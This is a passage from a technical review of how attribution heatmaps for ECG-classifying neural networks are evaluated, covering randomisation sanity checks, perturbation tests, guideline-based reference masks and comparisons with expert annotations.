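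An analyst could test which explanation holds by flattening one wave, such as the T wave, and running all ten networks on the altered signal. If their outputs fall by similar amounts but their maps differ, the attribution method is probably at fault. If their outputs fall by different amounts, the networks rely on different parts of the beat.

Results from other kinds of image vary widely. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained chest X-ray networks that differed only in the random seed or the order of the training data, and found that explanations were about 33% consistent on their own measure. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people would judge images to be, with ten seeds for each design. Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent within a design. Maps from LIME,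 which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input, were also highly consistent, with a correlation of about 0.85. In Utrecht, Grad-CAM's consistency varied more than that of any other method, so its stability evidently depends on the network and the data.

How much instability matters depends on how the attribution is used. A hospital auditing one network needs attributions that accurately reflect that network, even if retrained versions produce different ones. But if a researcher uses a heatmap to argue that some part of the beat carries an unknown sign of disease, the same finding should appear after retraining.

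### Replacing the learned weights

The randomisation test comes from image research. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some attribution maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in a picture without using a trained network. They proposed replacing the output layer's weights with random values, recomputing the map and comparing it with the original, then repeating this for each layer below until no learned weights remain. A map that still resembles the original cannot reflect what the network learned. In a related test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

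On images, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signs kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, it stayed high, and a bird in the photograph remained recognisable in the map. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's outline, which on an ECG would include the QRS complex, remains in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

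Arends and colleagues ran this test on only one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation. For every method, the correlation with the original map fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the AUROC. After full randomisation, it was near zero for most methods, including Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the test on images. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some correlation, although the plain gradient had passed on images. A method's results on images are therefore a poor guide to its results on ECGs.

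The result of a sanity check also depends on the task and the details of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks designed so that the relevant object was known, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the random weights are drawn.

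In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that an attribution map should change when the model's weights change, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. Maps of pure noise rank extremely well because two independent noise maps are uncorrelated. The gradients of deep networks are noisy, which improves their ranking.

A faithful map should also keep some structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a sample, no later layer can, so the sample should score zero before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to stay influential. According to a theorem in the paper, if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. Binder and colleagues conclude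 that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but should not be used to choose between two methods that pass.

These arguments can explain why a correlation survives the early steps. They explain less well why SmoothGrad's correlation in the Utrecht study survived the last step, when no learned convolutional layer was left. Discarding the sign of the gradient may be part of the reason. Captum, the software package that Arends and colleagues used, returns absolute values for the plain gradient by default. If they kept that setting, some of the remaining correlation may mean only that the trained and random networks both respond to the same part of the beat, whether or not in the same direction.

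### Perturbing the highly scored samples

If an attribution map marks the samples a network relies on, altering those samples should lower the network's output more than altering others. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* describes the usual procedure for retinal images. Over twenty steps, a program replaces the highest-scored pixels with the average colour of the retina and records the network's output. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average output across the steps, so lower is better. For the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so higher is better. The same procedure applies to an ECG, with voltages in place of pixels.

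Such scores can depend heavily on how confident the network was in its original prediction. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compared a network trained on colour-coded ECGs with one trained on monochrome ECGs, in people with epilepsy. Its faithfulness scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 with the predicted probability. The colour network's maps seemed more faithful, but this advantage disappeared on the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, and it reversed for three methods. The eye study partly corrects for this dependence by also reporting the output on the original image minus the deletion score, and the insertion score minus the output on the blurred copy.

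Arends and colleagues measured the AUROC instead of the output for single patients. They replaced the 1% of samples with the highest absolute scores, ran the network again, and repeated this until they had altered 30% of the input. The AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level, when they used SmoothGrad to select the samples. It fell to about 0.65 for the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP, and to about 0.75 for most of the other methods. It fell only to 0.92 for Grad-CAM, so the networks still worked well after 30% of their input had been replaced based on Grad-CAM scores.

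The fall in accuracy after altering 30% of a signal should be compared with the fall after altering a random 30%, which may also be considerable. Arends and colleagues report no random comparison, so their result shows that Grad-CAM did worse than the other methods but not whether it did better than chance. *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) includes this control. Its deletion scores on two tasks were 0.605 and 0.507, compared with 0.719 and 0.689 for deleting parts of the sound in random order.

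Another comparison is to remove the lowest-scored samples first. The degradation score averages the difference between the two orders over m steps:

degradation score = (1/m) × Σ (output after removing the i lowest-scored samples − output after removing the i highest-scored)

A positive score means that removing the samples with high attributions did more harm. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) used a version of this score to compare eleven methods on arrhythmia detection.

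### Signals that no heart produces

Suppose a program replaces the QRS complex with zeros. The remaining signal has a T wave without the ventricular depolarization that must precede it, and the training data contained nothing like this. The network's output may fall because the deletion removed information the network relied on, or because the network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. The deletion score cannot distinguish between these causes.

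Training a new network on the altered signals would make them familiar, but the new network can then infer the class from the pattern of gaps, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. On a standard set of small photographs, a network given only the positions of the removed pixels reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

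Their solution is to fill each gap from its surroundings, so that neither the gap nor its shape stands out. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, solve the equations for all the missing pixels together, and add a little noise. In a single ECG lead, the same idea gives a straight line. If the samples between positions a and b are missing, then

new xᵢ = xₐ + [(i − a)/(b − a)] × (x_b − xₐ) + noise

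With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight attribution methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a fixed fill colour. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%.

Arends and colleagues adapted this procedure. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) objects that the procedure relies on properties of images and applies only to vision. That objection seems too strong for short gaps, since neighbouring ECG samples recorded at 500 a second are only 2 ms apart and usually have similar voltages. Long gaps are a problem, because a straight line across the whole QRS complex removes the signal of the ventricles discharging as completely as a row of zeros would.

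Rong and colleagues add noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the interpolation. Arends and colleagues did not train their networks on the altered ECGs, so in their version the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25, only disturbs the signal further. Where a gap is one sample long, interpolation nearly restores the original voltage, and most of the change comes from the noise. SmoothGrad scores sensitivity to small changes like these, so this version of the test may favour it. Grad-CAM's coarse maps mostly produce long gaps, which interpolation fills with straight lines. Some of the difference between 0.50 and 0.92 may therefore come from the shape of the gaps and not from faithfulness.

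Another solution is to include gaps in the original training, so that they are not new to the network during the test. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) chooses the gaps independently of the image and its label, so they carry no information about the answer. For a medical network already in use, the drawback is that this tests the attribution method on a different network.

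Even when samples are replaced with realistic values, a perturbation score does not show that a map has found the right feature. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) made artificial signals of 150 samples, each with a pattern such as a pulse or a wave hidden at a known place in noise. In some tests they replaced samples with noise of the same kind. The correlation between the degradation score and how well the map located the pattern was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29. In seven of the eight datasets the maps located the pattern better for the class with the larger or longer pattern, but in six of the eight the degradation score favoured the other class. The networks may have needed only the edge of a pattern, so a faithful map would not cover all of it. An average over all diagnoses could hide differences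 between classes, so ECG studies should report perturbation results for each diagnosis separately.

### Choosing a method when the tests disagree

| Method | Correlation after full randomisation | AUROC after perturbing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Some left | About 0.50 |
| Plain gradient | Some left | About 0.65 |
| Gradient × Input | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| DeepSHAP | Near zero | About 0.65 |
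| Grad-CAM | Near zero | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad did best on the retraining and perturbation tests but failed the randomisation test. Part of a SmoothGrad map may depend on what the network learned, which would explain the perturbation result. Another part may follow the ECG regardless of the weights, which would explain the randomisation failure and also make maps from retrained networks look alike. Some of the 0.82 may therefore not reflect learning.

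Anyone who uses SmoothGrad should therefore compute the same map from a randomised copy of the network and show the two together. If both maps highlight the QRS complex, that highlighting is weak evidence of what the network learned in training. Highlighting on the ST segment that appears only in the trained network's map is worth investigating.

Based on the Utrecht results, Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP look like safer starting points, since their maps lost their correlation under randomisation and only SmoothGrad had better perturbation results. But both methods give tall waves high scores, and the randomisation result comes from one network. Binder and colleagues found a different ranking on photographs. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on randomisation but clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients when they replaced parts of the image with blurred copies.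 The tests therefore have to be repeated on the network being explained.

### Success reported from one network

Some ECG papers from 2026 run such tests and report that their explanations pass. Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, trained a network to classify single beats and explained it with Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Deleting the highest-scoring 20% of features cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random deletion. The insertion score was 0.89 and the deletion score 0.21. After randomisation, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to 0.18.

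The marked samples evidently matter more than random ones, but random deletion is a weak control here because every input is centred on the R-peak. A rule that always marked the middle would probably also outperform it, without any knowledge of the network. Ranking samples by their distance from the R-peak would be a stronger control. The paper also gives one set of scores for two methods, although Grad-CAM behaved very differently from the others in Utrecht. The network receives four RR-interval measurements as well as the waveform, yet the paper divides all the attribution among the QRS complex, the P wave, the T wave and the baseline, leaving none for rhythm.

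Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore (2026), in *X-Beat*, classified images of ECGs and compared Grad-CAM maps from their trained network with maps from a random one. The correlation was −0.038, and the top 20% of the two maps overlapped by 0.139 (shared area divided by combined area). Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 0.11, so Grad-CAM clearly passed. This shows that training shaped the maps, but Grad-CAM also passed in Utrecht and then had the weakest perturbation result of all 12 methods.

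Tahsin and colleagues' own masking test is less reassuring, because hiding the borders of the image lowered confidence by 0.559, almost as much as the 0.599 drop from hiding the centre, where most of the waveform lies. They accept that the broader structure of the image may contribute to the output. The network may be using the margins, or any large blank area may lower its confidence, and the test cannot show which.

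Neither paper compares maps from retrained networks, and a common reporting standard would not require it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for at least one randomisation check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but it defines stability as the map changing little when the input changes slightly. Fatima and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the ECGs, which shifted the attribution by 3.8% on average.

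A heatmap can pass all four tests even when the network relies on a shortcut, because it may mark that shortcut correctly. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, warns that such evaluations often fail to reveal this reliance. Only someone who knows where the signs of the disease should appear will recognize the problem.

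## Comparing ECG attributions with the parts of the heartbeat

Researchers can check an attribution against physiology most strictly when the answer to the network's task lies at a known place in the signal. A network that estimates the height of the R-peak in lead V2 has to use the voltage at that peak, so a faithful attribution should mark that moment in that lead. Attributions for a diagnosis are harder to check because several signs can support it, but clinical guidelines still specify which part of the beat a doctor should inspect.

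### Measurements whose place is known

Wagner and colleagues trained networks to predict the heights of the P wave, the R-peak and the T wave. For each height, they checked whether four attribution methods put their scores in the right lead and at the right time, which makes six tests per method.

They report that the plain gradient passed all six. However, in one figure caption they describe every method as favouring the QRS complex, which would be an error when the network is measuring a P or T wave. Both statements could be true if a method can pass by marking the P wave more than usual while still marking the QRS complex most. In that case, passing would not guarantee that a reader can take the method's map at face value.

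The R-peak is the least informative target, because a method that follows the height of the signal will mark it whatever the network does. The P wave is a better target because it is low and comes just before the much taller QRS complex, so such a method will miss it.

Even for these tasks, the correct attribution map is not entirely obvious. A wave's height is its voltage minus the resting level, so the network must also use a level stretch of the trace. If it computes R-peak voltage minus resting voltage, the slope of its output with respect to the input voltage is +1 at the peak and −1 on the level stretch, so a map that marks both is correct.

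Limb leads I, II and III are voltage differences between the same three electrodes, so lead II always equals lead I plus lead III. A network can therefore measure the R-peak in lead II without using lead II, and a faithful map would then mark leads I and III. The chest leads have no such exact relation, so they are better for testing whether a method finds the right lead.

*Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (2021) describes a network that predicts seven measurements, including the PR interval, the height of the T wave and the QT interval (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). The paper reports that the network measured intervals and amplitudes more accurately than trained cardiologists, and explains the network's predictions with a modified Grad-CAM. Because an interval is the time between two points, a faithful attribution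 for the PR interval should mark the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex, and may leave much of the stretch between them blank.

In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* (2025), Storås, Mæland and colleagues also trained a network to predict intervals and amplitudes. They explained its predictions with nine methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Medical experts judged the heatmaps, and the researchers separately ran a perturbation test. Some methods were clearly inferior, and the best one depended on the measurement.

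The experts' judgements and the perturbation test disagreed considerably, even though the experts knew exactly what each output measured. Some maps may have looked right while marking samples that the network did not use. The network may also have computed an output in an unexpected way, such as by estimating a wave in one lead from the same wave in another, in which case a faithful map would look wrong to an expert.

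Storås and colleagues recommend applying several attribution methods to find the most suitable one. Analysts who follow this advice should report every attribution map they computed, because otherwise they can publish only the one that looks most medically plausible.

The size of the target also affects how methods rank. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* adapted two location measures to ECGs: a localisation score and the pointing game, which checks whether the highest attribution score falls in the right region. Across these and a perturbation measure, Grad-CAM performed much better than the other ten methods, although it had the weakest perturbation result in Utrecht. A coarse map can do well when the target is a whole abnormal beat and badly when it is an 80 ms ST segment. A ranking of methods therefore applies only to targets of similar length.

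### Turning guidelines into reference masks

Most medical networks output a diagnosis rather than a measurement. Gumpfer and colleagues used guidelines to define a reference mask for each of four diagnoses, marking the part of the heartbeat that is decisive for that diagnosis. Two cardiologists set the mask boundaries and checked them against median beats.

| Diagnosis | Stretch in the reference mask | Coverage by random scores |
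|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | PR interval | 34.0% |
| Ischaemia | ST segment | 38.1% |
| Right bundle branch block | QRS complex | 31.9% |
| Left bundle branch block | QRS complex | 31.9% |

They trained a separate convolutional network for each diagnosis on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second, 12-lead ECGs. The networks' AUROCs ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. The researchers then compared 13 attribution methods in five steps:

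1. Select the test recordings in which the network correctly detected the diagnosis.
2. Compute an attribution for each recording.
3. Cut two complete heartbeats from each recording, line them up and stretch or shrink each to 500 time steps.
4. Set negative scores to zero, scale the rest of each map to run from 0 to 1, and delete values below 0.05.
5. Combine the maps of all the beats and compare them with the reference mask.

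Combining attributions across many beats helps show whether a pattern is typical, which a single heatmap cannot do. One patient's heatmap may highlight the R-peak but not the ST segment because that patient's ECG is unusual. If the same pattern appears across a whole test set, it must come from the network, the attribution method or both.

Step 3 has a drawback because the parts of a heartbeat do not all shorten equally when the heart speeds up. A 90 ms QRS complex takes up 45 of the 500 time steps at 60 beats per minute but 90 of them at 120 beats per minute, so a mask with fixed boundaries cannot fit both heart rates.

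Gumpfer and colleagues tested how much the boundaries matter by widening and narrowing the masks. When they moved each edge by up to 10 steps, the ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same. When they widened the masks by 20 steps, the ischaemia mask included part of the QRS complex, and several methods that had scored below chance rose above it.

### Coverage and its correction for chance

Coverage is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the reference mask:

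coverage = 100 × Σ Mₜ Rₜ⁺ / Σ Rₜ⁺

Here Rₜ⁺ is the positive score at time step t, and Mₜ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. Both sums run over all beats, all 12 leads and all 500 time steps. If the positive scores add up to 2,000 and those inside the mask to 500, coverage is 25%.

The formula pools all the beats before dividing, so it gives more weight to beats whose maps have a larger total. Suppose one beat has a sharp map with a total of 10, of which 9 lies inside the mask, and another has a diffuse map with a total of 90, of which 27 lies inside. Their separate coverages are 90% and 30%, which average 60%, but the pooled coverage is 36 out of 100, or 36%. Step 4 scales every map to the same maximum, so diffuse maps have larger totals and dominate the result.

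A long mask will catch more attribution than a short one even if the scores are random. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore measured the coverage of random maps and computed

corrected coverage = 100 × (coverage − chance coverage) / (100 − chance coverage)

A method gets 0% if it does as well as random scores, 100% if it puts all its positive attribution inside the mask, and a negative value if it puts less attribution there than chance would.

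The chance figures also show how long the masks are. Random scores fall evenly across the beat, so a chance coverage of 38.1% means that the ischaemia mask fills about 38% of the beat. At 75 beats per minute, that is roughly 305 ms, while a typical ST segment lasts about 80 ms. The mask must therefore include neighbouring parts of the beat, probably much of the T wave. The correction allows for the mask's length, but "the ST segment" in these results refers to this longer stretch.

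### The missing ST segment

The ischaemia network produced the largest failure. LRP-ε put only 4.6% of its positive attribution inside the mask:

(4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) = −33.5 / 61.9 ≈ −54%

LRP-ε with SIGN, which uses only the direction of each voltage and discards its size, put 63.8% there:

(63.8 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) = 25.7 / 61.9 ≈ 41.5%

The lowest possible value for this mask is about −62%, which corresponds to zero coverage, so LRP-ε covered almost none of the ST segment. Both results come from the same network and recordings, so the difference of 59 percentage points in coverage is due entirely to the attribution rules.

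Gumpfer and colleagues blame the methods' dependence on the height of the signal, which enters the scores when a formula multiplies by the voltage. This is probably part of the reason, but it cannot be the whole reason. They also tested a copy of the ECG as a map, and it put 35.1% of its positive values inside the mask, far more than LRP-ε did. Gradient × Input, which also multiplies by the voltage, reached 47.7%.

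LRP-ε may have done so much worse than Gradient × Input because Gumpfer and colleagues chose a large ε. Nearly level stretches of the trace, such as the ST segment, tend to make weak contributions. The ε term absorbs these, so a large value may have removed much of the ST segment's score. Repeating the analysis with a much smaller ε would test this explanation.

The plain gradient and Gradient × SIGN differ only in the signs of their scores, yet their corrected coverages for ischaemia were −8.6% and 22.8%. The difference arises entirely because step 4 discards negative scores. When lowering the ST segment raises the network's output, the plain gradient gives that segment negative scores, so step 4 discards them.

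### How averages hid the failures

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one diagnosis, eight of them on ischaemia. The table gives corrected coverage for seven of the methods and for the copy of the ECG.

| Map | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% | 60.7% |
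| Gradient × Input | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 53.6% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 44.2% |
| LRP-ε | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% | 39.4% |
| Plain gradient | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% | 36.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% | 35.6% |
| Copy of the ECG | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% | 6.5% |

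DeepSHAP had the sixth-best average of the 13 methods but the second-worst result on its weakest diagnosis. Two of the four diagnoses use the QRS complex, which contains the tallest wave, as their mask. Methods that give high importance to tall waves do well on both, so DeepSHAP's average is respectable despite its failure on ischaemia. A different mix of diagnoses would have produced a different ranking.

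Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rank methods by their lowest corrected coverage across diagnoses. They argue that a hospital chooses one method and applies it to every condition, so the diagnosis it handles worst limits how far anyone can rely on it. By this measure, LRP-ε with SIGN comes first at 41.5% (95% confidence interval 40.0% to 43.1%). The other two SIGN methods each score about 23%, and Gradient × Input scores 15.5%. Only these four methods stayed above chance on every diagnosis.

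The confidence interval accounts for variation between samples of patients but not between trained networks, because the researchers trained only one network per diagnosis. Maps from retrained networks in Utrecht often differed substantially, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The copy of the ECG is a useful control because it contains no information about the network. On right bundle branch block, it scored 42.3%, compared with 29.4% for SmoothGrad × SIGN. The chance correction accounts for the length of the mask but not the height of the waves inside it. Reports of QRS complex coverage should therefore include the score for a copy of the ECG.

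### What coverage leaves out

The masks specify when attribution should occur but not in which lead. In right bundle branch block, doctors look for an M-shaped QRS complex in V1 and V2. In left bundle branch block, they look for a broad, notched R wave in V5 and V6. Both diagnoses have the same mask, so a map that marked the QRS complex only in uninformative leads could still score 100%. Gumpfer and colleagues examined the leads separately in histograms but did not distinguish between leads when calculating coverage.

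Coverage also doesn't measure how the attribution is spread within the mask. In bundle branch block, some methods marked only the tip of the R-peak, while the SIGN methods spread their scores along the QRS complex. Doctors recognise bundle branch block by the width and shape of the whole complex, but both patterns count equally towards coverage.

Atrioventricular block presents a similar problem. Its sign is a PR interval longer than 200 ms, which a network can measure from the interval's two ends. A faithful map might therefore mark the start of the QRS complex, just outside the mask, and have lower coverage as a result.

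Because the analysis uses only correct detections, it cannot explain false alarms. A network that relies on the ST segment in most patients but misclassifies electrical noise as ischaemia in others could easily pass this check.

The study also covers only one network architecture and one dataset, and it includes no rhythm diagnoses, which depend on the relation between beats. It tests 13 methods, all gradient-based, but not Grad-CAM or occlusion. The researchers disclose that some of them had proposed the SIGN methods, and they have published their code so that others can repeat the comparison.

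The main limitation is that Gumpfer and colleagues measured plausibility but did not test faithfulness. They avoided perturbation tests because altered ECGs may be unlike any in the training data. They assume that their networks use the guideline signs, citing the networks' accuracy and earlier work in which attributions for the same architecture fell mostly on the expected leads. Accuracy is weak support because a network can also achieve it through a shortcut, and the earlier work relies on the kind of attribution that is in question.

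### Choosing the method that agrees with the guideline

Analysts who choose an attribution method for its high coverage can miss that a network doesn't follow the guideline. Suppose a network for detecting ischaemia responds to electrical hum between beats. One method marks the hum and gets a coverage of 10%, while another tends to mark the ST segment whatever the network responds to, and gets 64%. An analyst who picks the second method will wrongly report that the network uses the same part of the ECG as a cardiologist.

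A rule that coloured only the reference mask would get a perfect score without using the network. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that high coverage does not establish faithfulness. A difference in coverage between two methods also does not show which is more faithful to the network.

There is some evidence that the maps from LRP-ε with SIGN vary with the diagnosis. The method put 71.4% of its attribution in the PR interval for atrioventricular block, 63.8% in the ST segment for ischaemia and 87.0% in the QRS complex for right bundle branch block. A single fixed map could not produce all three figures unless the masks overlapped heavily, because they add up to 222% and a map has only 100% to distribute. The variation could come from the network or from the shape of the patients' heartbeats.

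The analyst could distinguish between these two explanations with a randomisation test, computing coverage again on the randomised network. If coverage of the ST segment stayed near 64%, the method would be finding the segment from the shape of the signal. If it fell to about 38%, the original result would depend on what the network had learned.

It is safer to choose the attribution method before measuring coverage on the network that diagnoses ischaemia. Analysts can train the same architecture to predict the level of the ST segment in one chest lead, and keep the methods that highlight that segment in that lead. They can then apply randomisation and perturbation tests and settle on one method and its settings before computing coverage for the ischaemia network. Low coverage would then be evidence about that network, because analysts could no longer switch methods to get a higher result.

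### Regions marked by experts

An expert can mark the decisive parts of an individual ECG, whereas a reference mask is the same for every patient with a given diagnosis. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions with these expert marks. CineECG uses the 12 leads to reconstruct the path of the electrical impulse through the heart and draws it in a three-dimensional model.

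They trained one network on ordinary 12-lead signals and another on CineECG paths, using 8,000 recordings, half normal and half abnormal. Each input covered 400 ms, from the QRS complex to the T wave. The 12-lead network classified 83.1% of the test recordings correctly and the CineECG network 79.1%. Two experts then marked the important stretches in 20 other recordings, half of them normal, without seeing the labels or the networks' outputs.

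The researchers also transferred attributions from the 12-lead network to the CineECG path. They added up the scores of all 12 leads at each moment and coloured the corresponding point on the path with the total. To compare the maps with the experts' marks, they used the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × length marked by both / (length marked by the map + length marked by the expert)

If a map marks 100 ms, an expert marks 80 ms and they share 50 ms, the Dice score is 100/180, or 0.56. The transferred maps averaged 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.62). Ordinary 12-lead maps averaged 0.47 (0.44 to 0.52), and maps computed directly from the CineECG network averaged 0.49.

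Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that the transfer filters out unstable scores and makes the important region easier to locate. But the comparison is uneven because experts marked the ECG and the CineECG path separately, so the two kinds of map had different targets. A 12-lead map can also be penalized for marking the wrong moments in a particular lead, while a transferred map has only one score for each moment.

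The researchers chose the attribution method, the treatment of negative scores and the cut-off for "marked" by finding the combination with the highest Dice score on the same 20 recordings. Four methods, three treatments and 101 cut-offs gave 1,212 combinations for the 12-lead maps, and CineECG had twice as many because its attributions could come from either network. Searching more combinations tends to produce a higher maximum even when none is better, and the confidence intervals do not account for this search.

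A Dice score also needs a comparison with chance. If the experts marked 155 of the 400 ms, a map that marked everything would also score 0.56 (310/555). The cut-offs the researchers tried included zero, which can mark nearly the whole signal. They recognise that a cut-off near zero would mean the map had failed to locate anything, but they give no Dice score for a map that marks everything.

The attributions matched the experts' annotations slightly better when the network misclassified the recording (0.57) than when it classified it correctly (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues suggest that the attribution had located the abnormality even though the network's last stage misclassified it. Alternatively, the attribution may partly follow the shape of the signal regardless of the network's output. With 20 recordings divided into two groups, the difference may also be due to chance.

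One of their examples supports the idea that the signal's shape affects the map. In a patient with a block in one branch of the heart's conduction system, the network was more than 99% certain of an abnormality, and its map matched the expert's marks well (Dice score 0.71). But the attribution dropped close to zero wherever the trace crossed the zero line, even in the middle of the QRS complex. The researchers suspect vanishing gradients, but Integrated Gradients, the method they used here, would produce the same dips with a flat reference input, because it multiplies the average gradient by the voltage.

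*Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* (2025) reports much closer agreement with three heart rhythm specialists. The correlation between their marks and the algorithm's averaged 0.94 for premature ventricular contractions (early beats that start in the ventricles) and 0.96 for atrial flutter (a fast, regular rhythm of the atria). These correlations are not directly comparable with Dice scores. Premature ventricular contractions are also easy to find because they are usually wide and look different from the beats around them. A program that marked any unusual beat might therefore agree with the specialists almost as well, and would be a better control than random marks.

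### Colouring the ECG before the network reads it

How an ECG is presented to a network can also affect attributions. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* used two networks that took images of single heartbeats as input, one in colour and the other in monochrome. The two images of each beat were identical except that the colour version had the area beneath the QT interval filled in.

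The colours came from the QT nomogram, a chart that estimates the risk of torsades de pointes, a dangerous ventricular rhythm, from the QT interval and heart rate. The researchers trained both networks on recordings from 22 healthy volunteers in a drug trial, then tested them on people with epilepsy in the UK Biobank, a large health study. At the first visit, the AUROC was 0.903 for the colour network and 0.719 for the monochrome network.

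Eight attribution methods produced maps for every at-risk beat. At the first visit, seven of them focused better on the QT region when the image was coloured. The localisation score rose from 0.695 to 0.809 for the plain gradient and from 0.692 to 0.801 for Integrated Gradients, but fell from 0.825 to 0.736 for LRP. Colour also made nearly all the maps more stable under small changes to the input. The second visit gave similar results, but with largely the same patients. The at-risk beats came from only 17 people at the first visit and seven at the second.

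The same nomogram determined both the colours and the labels, so the colour network received a strong hint about the answer. The researchers acknowledge this, but they also say that colour adds no information to the signal. Colour may have added information to the images the networks received, however, because it depends on heart rate, and an image of a single beat does not normally show how long the next beat took to arrive. If so, comparing the accuracy of the colour and monochrome networks would be unfair.

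The improvement in localisation may also have a simpler explanation. The coloured area and the region used to score the maps are nearly the same, so a method that follows contrast in the image would score higher whatever the network had learned. The gains in localisation and stability persisted for most methods on the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, while the gain in faithfulness disappeared. One would expect this pattern if the coloured area attracts attribution without making it more accurate.

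The researchers propose repeating the experiment with an arbitrary colour scheme. If arbitrary colours improved localisation just as much, the clinical design of the colours could not explain the improvement. Computing the maps from a network with random weights would show how much of the improvement comes from the picture alone.

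## Checking rhythm diagnoses against the timing between beats

A reference mask marks a stretch of the heartbeat, so it cannot mark an irregular rhythm, which lies in the timing between beats. The two main signs of atrial fibrillation (AF) are a missing P wave and uneven RR intervals. The missing P wave has a location, just before the QRS complex, but uneven RR intervals do not, because the length of an interval is not a property of either R-peak or of any sample between them.

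### What a coloured R-peak can mean

A network that times heartbeats must first detect them, most easily by their R-peaks, so its heatmap will probably highlight those peaks. A network that responds to R-peak height can produce the same heatmap. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* concludes from Guided Grad-CAM maps that its network uses irregular RR intervals, because the maps highlighted stretches with variable timing. But timing varies throughout a recording of AF, so any map that highlights the beats will highlight such stretches.

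Heatmap highlighting just before the QRS complex is ambiguous too. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the P-wave region in AF, and interprets this as a sign that the network detects the loss of the P wave. The network could equally have responded to f waves in the same place.

The slopes behind a heatmap can separate height from timing to a limited extent. If every voltage in one QRS complex grows by a small percentage, the output changes in proportion to

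height sensitivity = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

which is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores for that complex. If the complex keeps its shape but arrives slightly later, each voltage changes according to how steeply the trace rises or falls at that point:

timing sensitivity = −Σᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

The second sum fails for a perfectly even rhythm, because moving one beat slightly earlier or later makes the rhythm equally uneven. An output that depends on unevenness is therefore at its lowest point, where the slope is zero. Only a larger change in timing can reveal the effect.

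### Editing the intervals and the P waves

An analyst can separate the effect of beat timing from that of R-peak height by moving the beats without changing their shape. Suppose a recording has normal P waves and even RR intervals of 0.80 s, and the classifier gives it a low output for AF. The analyst lengthens or shortens the level stretch between each T wave and the next P wave until the RR intervals are 0.62, 0.95, 0.71 and 1.10 s. Every R-peak keeps its height, so height cannot explain a rise in the AF output.

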